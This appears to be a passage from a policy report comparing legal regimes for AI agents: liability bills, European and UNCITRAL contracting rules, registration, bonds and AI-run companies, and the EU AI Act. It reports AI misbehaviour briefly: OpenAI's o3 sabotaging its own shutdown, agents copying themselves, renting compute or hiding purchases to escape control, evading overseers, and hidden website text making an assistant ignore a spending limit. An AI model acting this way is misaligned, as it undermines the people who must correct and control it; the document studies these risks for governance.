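Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose article Weil was answering, suggested nuclear power as a model. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires power companies to insure themselves up to a limit and caps their liability at that limit. The cap makes insurance easier to buy, but the public bears the largest losses. Weil thinks a cap is tolerable for nuclear plants, which regulators know how to make safe, but wrong for frontier AI, which nobody knows how to make safe.

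TechNet points out that an AI's output depends on its training data, later changes, the user's instructions and much else, so it is very hard to trace an injury to a particular decision by the developer. This is true, but the Rhode Island bills require the victim to connect the injury only to the AI's conduct. The negligence rule that TechNet prefers requires her to find the developer's mistake and show that it caused the injury. Under the bills, she still has to know which agent did the damage, and registration could help with that.

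Some harms have no legally traceable cause. Weil gives the example of an open release by Meta that helps Chinese laboratories catch up, which pressures OpenAI to hurry and release a dangerous system. No court would hold Meta liable for the result, so Weil accepts that open releases may need direct regulation.

TechNet also objects that the developer of an open-weight model could be strictly liable for what strangers do with it. This is a strong objection to the 2026 Rhode Island bill, which would cover a student who released a small model for free. It is weaker against the 2025 bill, which applied only to training runs above $100 million and made the developer liable only if no user or modifier could have anticipated the conduct. Neither bill would make a developer liable if a terrorist deliberately used its open model to design a weapon.

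The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill is stricter with open releases. A developer escapes liability if someone else substantially altered the model, but not if it should have known that the release would make the alteration possible. Since people routinely remove the safety training from open models, their developers would rarely escape liability. The bill on catastrophic harm makes a developer that releases weights liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of the release. Its general rule has no foreseeability requirement or time limit, and it is unclear whether the five-year clause narrows that rule for open models or adds to it. If it narrows the rule, developers of open models would have more protection than developers that keep their models on their own servers and can still switch them off.

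## European model rules for agents that make contracts

Scherer's act, the Brazilian bill, the Chinese Model Law and the liability bills don't settle attribution, so they leave open whether the gas tariff that the heating agent accepted binds the landlord. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, a model statute of 25 articles published in May 2025, provides an academic answer for consumers. It is one of the few drafts devoted entirely to agents. It defines a "digital assistant" as an AI-driven application that a consumer uses to make or carry out contracts.

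These rules would cover a tenant who uses an agent to do her shopping, but presumably not the landlord, because he lets flats as a business.

### How the institute drafts

The European Law Institute is an independent non-profit that writes model rules and recommendations on European law. Its members come from 64 countries and include law faculties, law firms and associations of judges and notaries, according to an interview with its president in the newsletter of the European land registrars' association (ELRA, 2025).

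Four law professors, called reporters, wrote the rules on digital assistants: Christian Twigg-Flesner, Christoph Busch, Marie Jull Sørensen and Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, who has since become the institute's president. They started in March 2022 with a small project team. An advisory committee and more than forty other members commented on their work. Observers came from the European Commission, the consumer organisation BEUC and the retailers' association EuroCommerce.

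The reporters first examined whether existing EU consumer law could deal adequately with consumers using digital assistants, according to slides for a 2023 seminar at the University of Reading. Their interim report of December 2023, the European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*, set out eight principles and suggested changes to the main EU directives. The model rules followed in a second phase.

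The European Law Institute's council scrutinised the drafts, and its fellows adopted the final text on 15 April 2025, according to the institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The vote made the rules the institute's official position. The articles come with commentary, which helps parliamentary drafters change the wording without losing the purpose. Twigg-Flesner admitted that the work had not been easy, partly because the reporters were unsure what the technology could do.

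### Made-to-measure curtains

Suppose the tenant wants thermal curtains and tells her assistant to spend no more than €150. It orders a €900 pair made to measure for a window twice as wide as hers. EU law lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, but this right doesn't cover goods made to the customer's specifications, so she needs another way to get out of the contract.

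The European Law Institute's model rules separate two contracts. A consumer whose digital assistant buys curtains has one contract with the supplier of the assistant, which may be built into a product such as a fridge, and another with the curtain shop. The institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), an account of a launch event, explains the main articles on each contract.

Article 6 requires the supplier to let the consumer confirm a purchase or object to it, or else to let her opt out entirely. If the assistant has to wait for confirmation, she sees the price of €900 and refuses. If it goes ahead unless she objects, she has to read its message in time to stop the purchase. If she opts out, the assistant presumably buys without checking with her. Many people will choose this, because an assistant that asks about every purchase saves little effort. A sensible compromise would be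 a spending threshold, so that the assistant buys milk without asking but checks with her about anything above €50.

The reporters' earlier principles covered letting consumers set the assistant's parameters and protecting it from manipulation. A consumer's €150 spending limit is one such parameter. It is most useful if the assistant cannot exceed it, for instance because the payment card has the same limit. If the limit is only an instruction in a chat window, the assistant may misread it, or hidden text on the shop's website may cause the assistant to ignore it.

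*Disclosure and conflicts of interest.* Suppose the supplier earns a 10% commission from shops, so it makes €90 on these curtains but would have made at most €15 on a pair within her limit. Article 12 deals with such conflicts. Disclosure alone would do little for a consumer who has opted out of checking purchases, unless the supplier tells her about the commission before she starts using the assistant. The interim report also has principles on what traders must tell consumers before a sale and on disclosing the use of an assistant. These are harder to apply when software reads the information. The shop may have stated the width of the curtains clearly, and the assistant may still have failed to take it into account.

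Under Article 15, a supplier that becomes aware of a problematic trader must warn its users. This could be very useful, because the supplier may see thousands of purchases from a shop when each customer sees one. But because the duty applies only once the supplier is aware of a problem, it also gives the supplier a reason not to investigate traders closely.

Article 22 limits attribution when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. If the tenant's assistant has a €150 limit and spends €900, she could probably argue successfully that nobody could reasonably expect this, so the contract with the shop does not bind her. She would probably lose if it had paid €140 for curtains that another shop sold for €110, because people expect an assistant to miss the best price sometimes. A €160 purchase is harder, because a court would have to decide whether consumers can reasonably expect an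 assistant to obey a limit exactly, though most people would say they can.

If the contract does not bind the customer, the shop has cut expensive cloth for someone who owes it nothing. At the event, Sophia Tang, a professor at Wuhan University, raised this problem of fairness to traders. The rules have a chapter on suppliers' liability to third parties, so the shop could presumably try to recover its loss from the assistant's supplier. Tang thought some of the liability provisions might be too heavy for suppliers and discourage innovation.

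The participants also discussed a good argument for making the supplier pay, which is that the supplier can do the most to prevent the error. The supplier can also spread the cost. If one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong and costs €900, it can cover the loss by charging 90 cents more per purchase. The shop cannot do this as easily because it does not know which assistants are unreliable. But if the supplier is insolvent, the shop bears the loss on the curtains.

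Tang also questioned the theory behind the rules. The institute treats assistants as tools, not legal agents, but she noticed several agent-like features. Article 22 does resemble the ordinary rule that an employee who exceeds his authority may not bind his employer. The label matters less than the outcome here, since under either theory somebody has to decide how far the consumer's instructions reached.

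### UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions

Under UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), the landlord's position would be clearer but less favourable. UNCITRAL is the United Nations commission that harmonises trade law. Government delegations negotiate its texts, so the Model Law is included here for comparison with the academic drafts. UNCITRAL adopted it in July 2024, and the General Assembly passed a resolution on it that December. The UN Information Service (2024) described it as a framework for automation in international contracts, including contracts made between machines.

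The Model Law defines an automated system as one that can act without a person necessarily reviewing or intervening. This covers simple ordering programs as well as AI agents. According to an earlier UNCITRAL working paper, AI worried the drafters because it may be hard to explain what an autonomous system did or to trace its action to what a particular party wanted.

Article 7 does not require that inquiry. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The landlord uses the heating agent to find cheaper gas, so its choice of tariff is attributed to him. Even if he did not expect that choice, attribution "shall not be denied on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected".

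Article 8 protects the landlord in a narrow set of cases. The other party may not rely on the agent's action if the landlord could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that he did not expect it. If the agent orders 600 thermostats after telling the seller that the block has six flats, the seller should suspect a mistake. If it orders 12, the seller has no reason to suspect one, and the landlord must pay.

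The two texts therefore protect different people. The institute's rule looks at what people could reasonably expect of the assistant, while Article 8 also looks at what the seller could have known. The difference shows if the tenant and the landlord each tell an agent to spend up to €150 on curtains, with no special agreement with the shop:

| What the agent does | Tenant, under the institute's rules | Landlord, under the Model Law |
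|---|---|---|
| Pays €140 when another shop charges €110 | Probably bound | Bound |
| Pays €900, and the shop has no reason to suspect an error | Probably not bound | Bound |
| Pays €900 because the shop hid instructions in its website | Probably not bound | Probably not bound |
| Pays €900 after its user has confirmed the price | Probably bound | Bound |

The two texts disagree on the second row. A business can choose its software and insure itself, so holding it to the contract is reasonable, and sellers could hardly trade with agents if every buyer could cancel by blaming the software. That reasoning is much weaker for a consumer. Article 7 of the Model Law does not affect other rules on the consequences of attribution, so a country could enact both texts and give consumers the extra protection.

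Neither test is easy to apply when the seller also uses an agent. Nobody at the seller's office reads the order for 600 thermostats, so a court would have to ask what the seller should have known about it. One workable answer is to expect a seller's system to flag orders that a sensible employee would query.

### Purchases that lead to something dangerous

Both texts govern ordinary transactions, and neither has a rule on dangerous capabilities. Suppose an agent rents €50,000 of cloud computing to run copies of itself. The institute's rules might free a consumer from having to pay, while the Model Law would probably require a business user to pay. In both cases the copies keep running until somebody notices, and neither text is designed to make the cloud company report the purchase or let an official halt the agent. ControlAI's bill, by contrast, treats an agent's ability to acquire such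 resources as a warning sign of superintelligence.

Article 6 might help by accident, because a user who has to confirm each purchase could refuse this one. But the safeguard works only if the agent shows the user every purchase and describes it accurately. An agent trying to escape human control may not do that, unlike an assistant that buys the wrong curtains by mistake.

Neither text would help the shopkeeper with the burst pipe, because she had no contract with the landlord's agent. Her claim depends instead on the liability rules in the other drafts.

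### The Digital Fairness Act and a private substitute

No legislature appears to have adopted the institute's rules. LexisNexis (2024) reported in *EU considers regulating AI-enabled automated contracting* that the European Commission was studying the subject and might legislate through the Digital Fairness Act, a planned reform of EU consumer law. The Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts* describes data collection and analysis on automated contracting but does not propose legislation.

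At the institute's event, Dirk Staudenmayer, the official responsible for the digital transition in the Commission's justice department, praised the rules' contribution to legal certainty but warned that some provisions might go too far and impose rigid duties. His warning was not encouraging, because his department would have to write any law based on the rules.

The debate over the Digital Fairness Act has mostly been about topics other than agents. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a think-tank report that Busch helped to write, covers general principles of consumer law, digital contracts and subscriptions, the protection of minors, addictive design and personalisation. It doesn't treat agents as a separate topic, though rules on them could fit under digital contracts. BEUC, which had observed the institute's project, does give agents a heading in its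 *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Two and a half years after the institute's interim report, BEUC asks the EU for another assessment of how consumer law applies when AI makes or alters contracts. It also asks the EU to close any gaps and keep consumers' existing rights, including access to information before they buy.

Busch returned to the subject in July 2026 with CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, which examines how consumer law could work for both humans and machines. He argues that the EU regulated online platforms only after a few companies had come to dominate, when intervention was difficult and expensive, and that shopping by agents has not reached that stage. He is right that rules are harder to change once companies have built their products around them, but the reporters' own uncertainty about the technology is a reason to keep the first law short.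 Twigg-Flesner's *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* (2025) recommends the model rules as a template for the UK.

Meanwhile, the European Law Institute is working with UNCITRAL on contract terms that companies can use without waiting for a statute. The project runs until March 2027, according to the institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. Legislation will probably take time because lawmakers have other priorities, according to *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a May 2026 working draft that the institute has not approved.

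Much in the draft depends on the word "unexpected". The drafters found no agreed definition and offer three. Suppose a landlord and a plumbing merchant agree that their agents may trade spare parts in orders of up to €5,000. The landlord privately tells his agent to spend no more than €500, but it orders a pump for €3,000.

Under the first definition, an outcome is unexpected if it falls outside the limits in the contract, so this order is expected. The third definition uses the limits the user set in accordance with the contract, so the order is unexpected. The second depends on what the parties could reasonably expect, and a court might decide either way. The first is the fairest to the merchant, who could not see the €500 limit. The third suits the landlord better, but he could use a private setting to get out of a bad bargain, unless the contract required him to share the setting with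 the merchant.

The companies could also agree which systems their agents may run on. Under one optional clause, a company that used any other system would bear the consequences of its actions, compensate the other side for losses and give up the defence that an outcome was unexpected.

This approach is practical for companies that trade with each other regularly and can negotiate. A consumer usually has to accept whatever terms the supplier or platform offers. The reporters therefore started with businesses, and note that terms for consumers would need adjusting to comply with the law on unfair contract terms.

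## Proposals to register, bond or incorporate AI agents

UNCITRAL's Model Law attributes an agent's contract to the person who uses the agent, but this helps a seller only if the seller can identify that person. The shopkeeper under the burst pipe has the same problem if she doesn't know whose agent turned off the heating. Several academics have proposed ways to identify agents and to set aside money for the people they harm. Gillian Hadfield would have governments register agents, while Noam Kolt would keep the person responsible for each agent identifiable. Kevin Werbach would require a bond as well as registration. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib would have agents act through a new kind of company.

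### Which agent did it?

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 that lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's AI and sends small open-source agents to inspect nearby networks. Three months later the FBI calls, because one of these AIs used a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent named in the logs.

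Identifying AI agents involves two problems. The first, "thin" identity, is linking an agent's action to a human. The second, "thick" identity, is picking out the agent itself, as a lasting group of AI processes that pursue the same goals. Thin identity is hard partly because people who use agents risk being sued, so they prefer agents that nobody can trace.

Thick identity matters if the law is to penalise an agent directly. Arbel and his co-authors illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, Betty has no reason to behave, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If both are content whenever either succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's wrongs and transfer her own property to Betty before a court can seize it, so the law has to treat them as one.

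It is unclear which kind of twin an AI model resembles. In an experiment by Palisade Research that Arbel and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt said no other copies of them existed. This is some evidence that a model's behaviour depends on whether other copies survive, but small changes in wording often affect AI models for other reasons.

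An agent can also change gradually as its developer updates the AI model and the agent's memory grows, so a register entry that was accurate in January may be out of date by June.

### Hadfield's two registers

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) wants AI agents to have the same kind of public and durable identification as registered companies. A company that does business in a US state must give the state a name and an address for legal papers, so someone with a claim doesn't have to track down the shareholders.

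A legislature would decide who is liable, and the register would record its choice. If the legislature makes the user or developer strictly liable, the entry would name that person. If it makes the agent a legal person, able to sue and be sued, the entry would list the agent's own assets and obligations. Hadfield adds that such an agent would need assets or insurance to pay claims.

Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration, much as employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. If an agent broke the law, officials could revoke its registration, and its customers and suppliers would have to stop dealing with it. Hadfield calls this a form of off-switch. Revocation would cut off the agent's trade but would not stop the program, so an unregistered heating agent could still control the boiler.

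Her other register, which she proposed in July 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, covers the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. Developers would confidentially tell the government how large a model was, how much computation and data they had used, how they had tested it, and what they knew of its abilities and risks. They would not have to pass a test. The initial threshold was just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the aim was to inform officials about systems they did not yet understand.

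Commercial buyers would have to check this register too. Thousands of agents may run on one AI model, so suspending its registration could halt them all if their software checks the register often enough. Hadfield suggests that the software might check every time it calls the model. She leaves open whether a business must check when it downloads an open-weight model for internal use.

Her article contains no draft clauses. A drafter would have to decide whether each copy of an agent needs its own registry entry, which purchases are too small to require a check, and how an owner can contest a revocation. A revocation clause should also bind the owner, who could otherwise immediately register another copy.

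Hadfield would leave many of the technical safety requirements to private regulators, under the regulatory markets scheme she and Jack Clark proposed. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license several regulators to work out how developers should achieve it. Developers would choose their regulator, which gives regulators a reason to be lenient. Hadfield relies on the threat of losing the licence to prevent this. The threat is credible for car accidents, which officials can count, but less credible for a rare catastrophe, because officials would have nothing to count until it happened.

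### Kolt and the law of agency

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, such as a letting agent who signs leases for a landlord. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses it to analyse AI agents. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which sites the agent may use, when it must ask for consent, and whether it may delegate work to other agents. Lawyers have long dealt with these questions about human agents, as well as what agents must disclose and how loyal they must be.

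The usual remedies are to reward an agent for good work, monitor it and enforce the rules against it. Kolt doubts that these will work for software that makes decisions people cannot interpret and operates at great speed and scale. He therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to support the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability.

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) describes Kolt's visibility measures as mandatory requirements that keep a responsible human legally identifiable. Kolt presents visibility as a principle of governance, so a legislature would need to turn it into duties. The most useful duties would require an identifier that every copy and sub-agent carries, and a record of who delegated what to whom. The statute would also need to specify who may see the name linked to the identifier.

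An article in AI Frontiers describes one way to register agents. A third party records each agent's details in advance, including its authority and its user, and other parties look up as much as the transaction warrants. A bookshop might check nothing, while a bank could demand proof of authority before moving a large sum. Because these checks are optional, a careless seller could skip them, which Hadfield's rule would not allow.

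Identifying the landlord behind an AI agent does not make him liable for the harm it causes. Some scholars would hold him liable for the agent's wrongs, as an employer is for an employee's. But as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out, that rule applies only when the employee has committed a tort, and an agent with no legal duties to breach cannot commit one. A statute could give agents legal duties or, like the Rhode Island bill, judge their conduct by human standards.

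Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think it is a mistake to apply agency law directly to software. They use it to identify problems that engineers should prevent. Much of this prevention would rely on APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another, because an API can block a request whatever the agent intends. They would also train agents to avoid conflicts of interest, a goal they find missing from current work on value alignment.

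This is good advice for the landlord. A boiler interface that prevented any flat from falling below 5°C would have protected the pipes, whereas a register helps only after the damage is done. But somebody has to think of the limit beforehand, and if nobody does, the shopkeeper still needs someone to sue.

### Werbach's bond

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three tiers of registration:

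- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration gives it a defined legal status and offers legal protections as a reason to join.
- Full registration also requires a surety bond, which guarantees payment of claims up to a fixed sum, and a contract for resolving disputes that both people and software can read.

Werbach borrows from company law. Limited liability, which caps what an owner can lose, would encourage registration, but courts could remove it in cases of abuse ("piercing the veil"). A blockchain would hold the register, and a program running on it would administer the bond. Werbach's abstract describes this as a framework and contains no statutory language or bond amount.

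A bond gives the victim money without a search for a solvent defendant, but bonding is harder when an agent can be copied. Suppose an agent has a $50,000 bond and twenty copies of it run twenty buildings. If all twenty buildings flood on the same night, a single bond split equally would provide $2,500 per building. A separate bond for each copy would provide up to $50,000 per building but require $1 million in guarantees. A household assistant that made seventeen copies of itself for a twenty-minute job would need another $850,000 in bonds. Bonding the owner would be more practical, with an amount that rises with the number of copies running and the damage they could do. The statute should also specify how victims share a bond that is too small and how soon the owner must replenish it.

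The dispute procedure covers fewer people than the bond. It can bind people who agreed to it when they dealt with the agent, but the shopkeeper never dealt with the heating agent. She would need a statute giving her the right to claim on the bond, either in court or through the procedure.

Private schemes have the same limit. Hadfield notes that private arrangements can only manage relations between the parties to a transaction or the members of a scheme, so protecting outsiders requires a public register. In April, researchers from Columbia University, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and two other companies published one such scheme, the Agentic Risk Standard. It would use escrow and insurance to protect, for example, a user whose agent loses $10,000 on a botched currency exchange (Fortune, 2026).

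Werbach also expects registration to produce the information that insurers need. For that, the statute must also require incidents to be recorded under the agent's identifier.

### Companies run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that humans own and AI agents run. A public record lists the owners' names. The A-corp can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

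The agent in charge receives a secret digital key, which it can use to issue limited permissions to other agents, such as permission for one copy to spend up to $100. A bank checks the permission without needing to know which copy it is dealing with. Any act that uses the A-corp's credentials is legally the A-corp's act, and the A-corp cannot plead that a junior agent exceeded its role. Investigators can trace each permission back to the key, and from there to the human owners.

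This addresses thin identity. For thick identity, Arbel and his co-authors rely on the agents' self-interest. The A-corp holds the money and computing power that its agents need to pursue their goals, so the agents in charge should share control only with agents that have the same goals. If they choose badly, the A-corp will waste its resources and fail. The surviving A-corps should each behave like a single agent and try to avoid owing damages, which would use up those resources.

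The A-corp proposal is ingenious because courts would never have to count copies. But it assumes that agents can judge one another's goals, and that badly run A-corps fail before they do serious harm. The article links to an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. A simulation like this can show that a model takes account of a penalty it knows about, but the theory depends on much more than that.

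The article only sketches how a legislature might create A-corps, and leaves the full list of their powers to later policy design. A statute would need a minimum capital requirement and a rule reversing transfers that empty an A-corp before a judgment. It would also need a rule on stolen keys, because under the current proposal a thief who used the key to order €50,000 of computing would apparently bind the A-corp.

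### A loss larger than the bond

Suppose the landlord's heating agent is registered, and the landlord has deposited a $50,000 bond. The burst pipe destroys $400,000 of the shopkeeper's stock. After the bond pays out, she is still short by $350,000, which the landlord could afford to pay.

Only Werbach's design includes a bond, but adding the same bond to the others makes them easier to compare. In the versions where the agent has its own assets, the landlord has given the agent or its A-corp $100,000 in addition to the bond.

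| Design | Who pays the remaining $350,000? |
|---|---|
| Hadfield, if the law makes users strictly liable | The landlord |
| Hadfield, if the agent is a legal person | $100,000 from the agent; the shopkeeper bears $250,000 unless the statute also lets her sue the landlord or developer |
| Kolt | The landlord or developer, if liability law makes either responsible; otherwise the shopkeeper |
| Werbach | Probably the shopkeeper, unless a court removes the landlord's limited liability |
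| A-corp | $100,000 from the A-corp; the shopkeeper bears $250,000 unless an exception applies |

The A-corp's exceptions are fairly broad. The landlord would pay the rest if he had given the A-corp too little capital, mixed its money with his own, used it for fraud or told the agents to do something wrongful. A developer that built the agent negligently would also remain liable. The shopkeeper would argue that an agent able to flood a building needs more than $150,000 behind it. A minimum capital requirement tied to the damage an agent could plausibly do would spare her from having to argue this in court.

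Limited liability also weakens the landlord's incentive to prevent the flood. If the chance of this flood is one in 100 each year, the expected loss is $4,000 a year. With an A-corp, the landlord risks only $150,000, so his expected loss is $1,500 a year. A frost alarm that prevents the flood and costs $2,000 a year is worth buying overall, but he would save money by going without it.

### The dispute over legal personality

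The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic persons" in a 2017 resolution. The practical argument is that a victim can sue the agent and collect from its assets. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in a passage that Brensing quotes, stress that a court must be able to seize those assets. Brensing borrows two cases from Google DeepMind researchers: the "orphan" AI, whose owner has disappeared, and the "escaped" AI, which its owner no longer controls. Assets held in such an agent's name may be the only money available to its victims.

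Arbel and his co-authors argue more broadly that an AI agent is often best placed to prevent the harm it causes, because its users cannot predict or supervise every decision. They compare this to a Wal-Mart employee going on a murderous rampage. It would be perverse, they argue, for the law to hold only Wal-Mart liable when the employee was best placed to prevent the killings.

Shawn Bayern argued that US company law might already allow a program to control a company. In response, the law professor Lynn LoPucki called for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, which he fears would mainly be useful for crime. Another worry is that a developer or user could put a dangerous agent in a company with almost no money and keep the profits elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute opposes AI personhood and prefers product liability.

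In reply, Arbel and his co-authors point to the public record of owners and to veil piercing, which they want courts to use aggressively. They also argue that making an owner pay for harm he could not practicably have prevented deters nothing. They overlook Weil's point about strict liability. The landlord may be unable to supervise the agent at night, but he chose to use it, and he might choose differently if he had to pay for floods. The shopkeeper's loss is also a reason to make somebody pay, whether or not doing so deters anyone.

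A statute could give A-corps legal personality without limited liability, making their owners liable for every unpaid judgment. Arbel and his co-authors would accept this if experience showed it was necessary. Victims would still benefit from the keys and the ownership record, but fewer people would set up A-corps voluntarily, so the statute would probably have to require them.

Brensing, an independent researcher with the AGI Rights Project, proposes a compromise in which AI systems would run operating companies inside holding companies that humans control. The holding company would bear ultimate liability. He is preparing a pilot with limited companies in the EU. If the holding company is also a limited company, claimants could recover only what it can pay, because its shareholders are protected too.

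The A-corp carries a different risk for advanced agents because it gives them lawful access to money and computing power, which ControlAI's bill treats as a warning sign. Arbel and his co-authors see this access as leverage, since a court can take the resources away. That leverage works unless the agent expects to escape the courts' reach and find computing power elsewhere.

### Unregistered and foreign agents

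Hadfield's rule would penalize commercial buyers for using an unregistered model, so foreign developers that want customers in a country would have to register there. Arbel and his co-authors would apply similar pressure through access to American markets and computing power. They don't expect voluntary adoption of A-corps to be enough.

Werbach hopes for a system that sustains itself without government mandates. But limited liability appeals most to people with assets to protect. An owner with no assets gains almost nothing from it, and may well be the one whose agent most needs a bond.

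A US Senate bill, S. 5051, offers a different incentive to register. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, companies that provide consumer agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission and certify that they meet duties on privacy, data use and cybersecurity. Large platforms would then have to let registered agents work on their services. Registering providers avoids the problem of counting copies, but a victim would still have to find out which provider's agent had harmed her and which customer it was acting for.

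In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose tying every registered agent to an identified legal person. They warn that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could cause broad economic instability. Trading partners' checks would do little to stop such an agent if it broke into computers instead of renting them, or used a registered agent's stolen credentials. It would have no bond and perhaps no traceable owner. A legislature could compensate its victims from a fund like Scherer's, financed by registration fees, but careful owners would then pay for harm done by agents that never registered.

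## What governments have enacted or proposed for AI agents

No legislature appears to have adopted a register, a bond or a new kind of company for AI agents. The laws in force in December 2026 cover agents mostly because they are AI systems, or because they run on a powerful AI model. China has a national policy that names agents, but it is not a statute, and Brazil's bill has yet to become law. The main European and American texts compare as follows:

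| Text | Names agents? | Prior permission? | Liability to victims? | Systems still in the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No general permit; providers assess high-risk systems before sale | None | Mostly exempt |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No | No | Strict liability for defective products | No |
| AI AGENT Act (US Senate bill) | Yes | Registration before an agent uses a large platform's interface | None | No |
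| California's frontier AI law | No | No | None | Partly, through duties on internal use |
| New York's frontier AI law | No | Registration of large developers | None | Partly |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | No | Disclosure statement from large developers | None | Yes, but at first only the duty to file |

### Which agents are high-risk in the EU

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, before agents were in wide use. Agents easily fit its definition of an AI system (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026), but most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems.

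An agent can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws already cover. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Recruitment is on the list, so an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that answers customers and issues refunds is usually not high-risk unless it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance.

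The landlord's heating agent is a borderline case. The list includes safety components in the supply of gas, heating and electricity, but the boiler in a single block of flats is hardly a supply network. However, the EU's law on gas appliances is among the product laws that can make an agent high-risk, so an agent sold as a safety component of the boiler could qualify. The strict rules might therefore cover the agent that poisoned the tenant by closing the vents, but they would not cover the one that only changed the heating timetable and burst the pipes.

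The Act is clearer than Brazil's draft about an employer that starts using an office agent to sort job applications. By giving the agent a new, high-risk purpose, the employer legally becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must supply information to help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Most providers will presumably rule them out in their terms, which would leave the employer to document somebody else's system without that help.

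### Checking and supervising a high-risk agent

A provider is the company that markets a system under its own name, and is usually the developer. Before selling a high-risk agent, it must manage the risks, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and show that the agent is accurate, robust and secure. For most of the listed uses, the provider then checks its own compliance and enters the system in an EU database, without waiting for an official to approve it. An outside body must assess some products. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, and suspend its use if the deployer has reason to think the agent is dangerous.

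The rule on human oversight resembles Article 20 of the Brazilian draft. Gardhouse and colleagues find it ill-suited to systems meant to run largely unsupervised, where the person who can stop the system may not be watching when something goes wrong.

Nannini and colleagues add that an agent trained by reinforcement learning may learn to evade its overseers. They recommend restricting what an agent can do by using controls outside the AI model that generates its decisions, which is close to Desai and Riedl's advice. Such controls do not depend on the agent's cooperation or on a person monitoring it at the time.

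Scherer did not decide whether an agent's learning counts as a departure from its certified version. Under the EU Act, an agent needs a new assessment after an unplanned change that affects its compliance, but not after changes the provider planned and documented in the first assessment. A provider can document only the learning it can predict, however. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

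If regulators agree, providers could not legally sell such agents for high-risk uses. The reasoning is similar to that of the *Science* proposal, but the EU rule would depend on how an agent is used, regardless of its capability, and would restrict selling the agent rather than building it.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has delayed these high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The technical standards that providers will use to show compliance were still being drafted in early 2026.

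### Rules for the AI model behind the agent

When an agent is built on another company's AI model, the EU AI Act applies one set of rules to the agent and another to the model. The rules for models are already in force. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must test it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

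The European Commission can also put a smaller model in this class, based on criteria that include the tools the model can use and its autonomy. Brazil's draft does not include autonomy in its criteria. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail and lists loss of control among the risks that companies must assess.

These rules have a gap for companies that turn chatbots into agents. Suppose the mail-order company bought its text imitator, which took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and added only the 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP spent training it to pursue profit. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if it adds more than a third of the original computation. This company added a quarter, so it would have none of the duties of a model provider, even though its training turned the text imitator into a long-term planner.

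The Act also does little about systems before their release. It exempts research, testing and development at that stage, except for tests in real-world conditions. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning, possibly during training, that a general-purpose model will cross the threshold. This notice does not let the Commission refuse the model.

### What the Act does not measure

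Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the Act's weaknesses with an experiment in which Anthropic had its AI model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

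The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, consistent and robust. These tests are reasonable for a system that reads X-rays, but the vending machine's loss came from a long series of decisions, not a single wrong answer. The article argues that robustness comes closest to covering this kind of failure, though developers still struggle to achieve it in agents. A vending machine is not high-risk, so the Act would not have required its provider to pass any of these tests.

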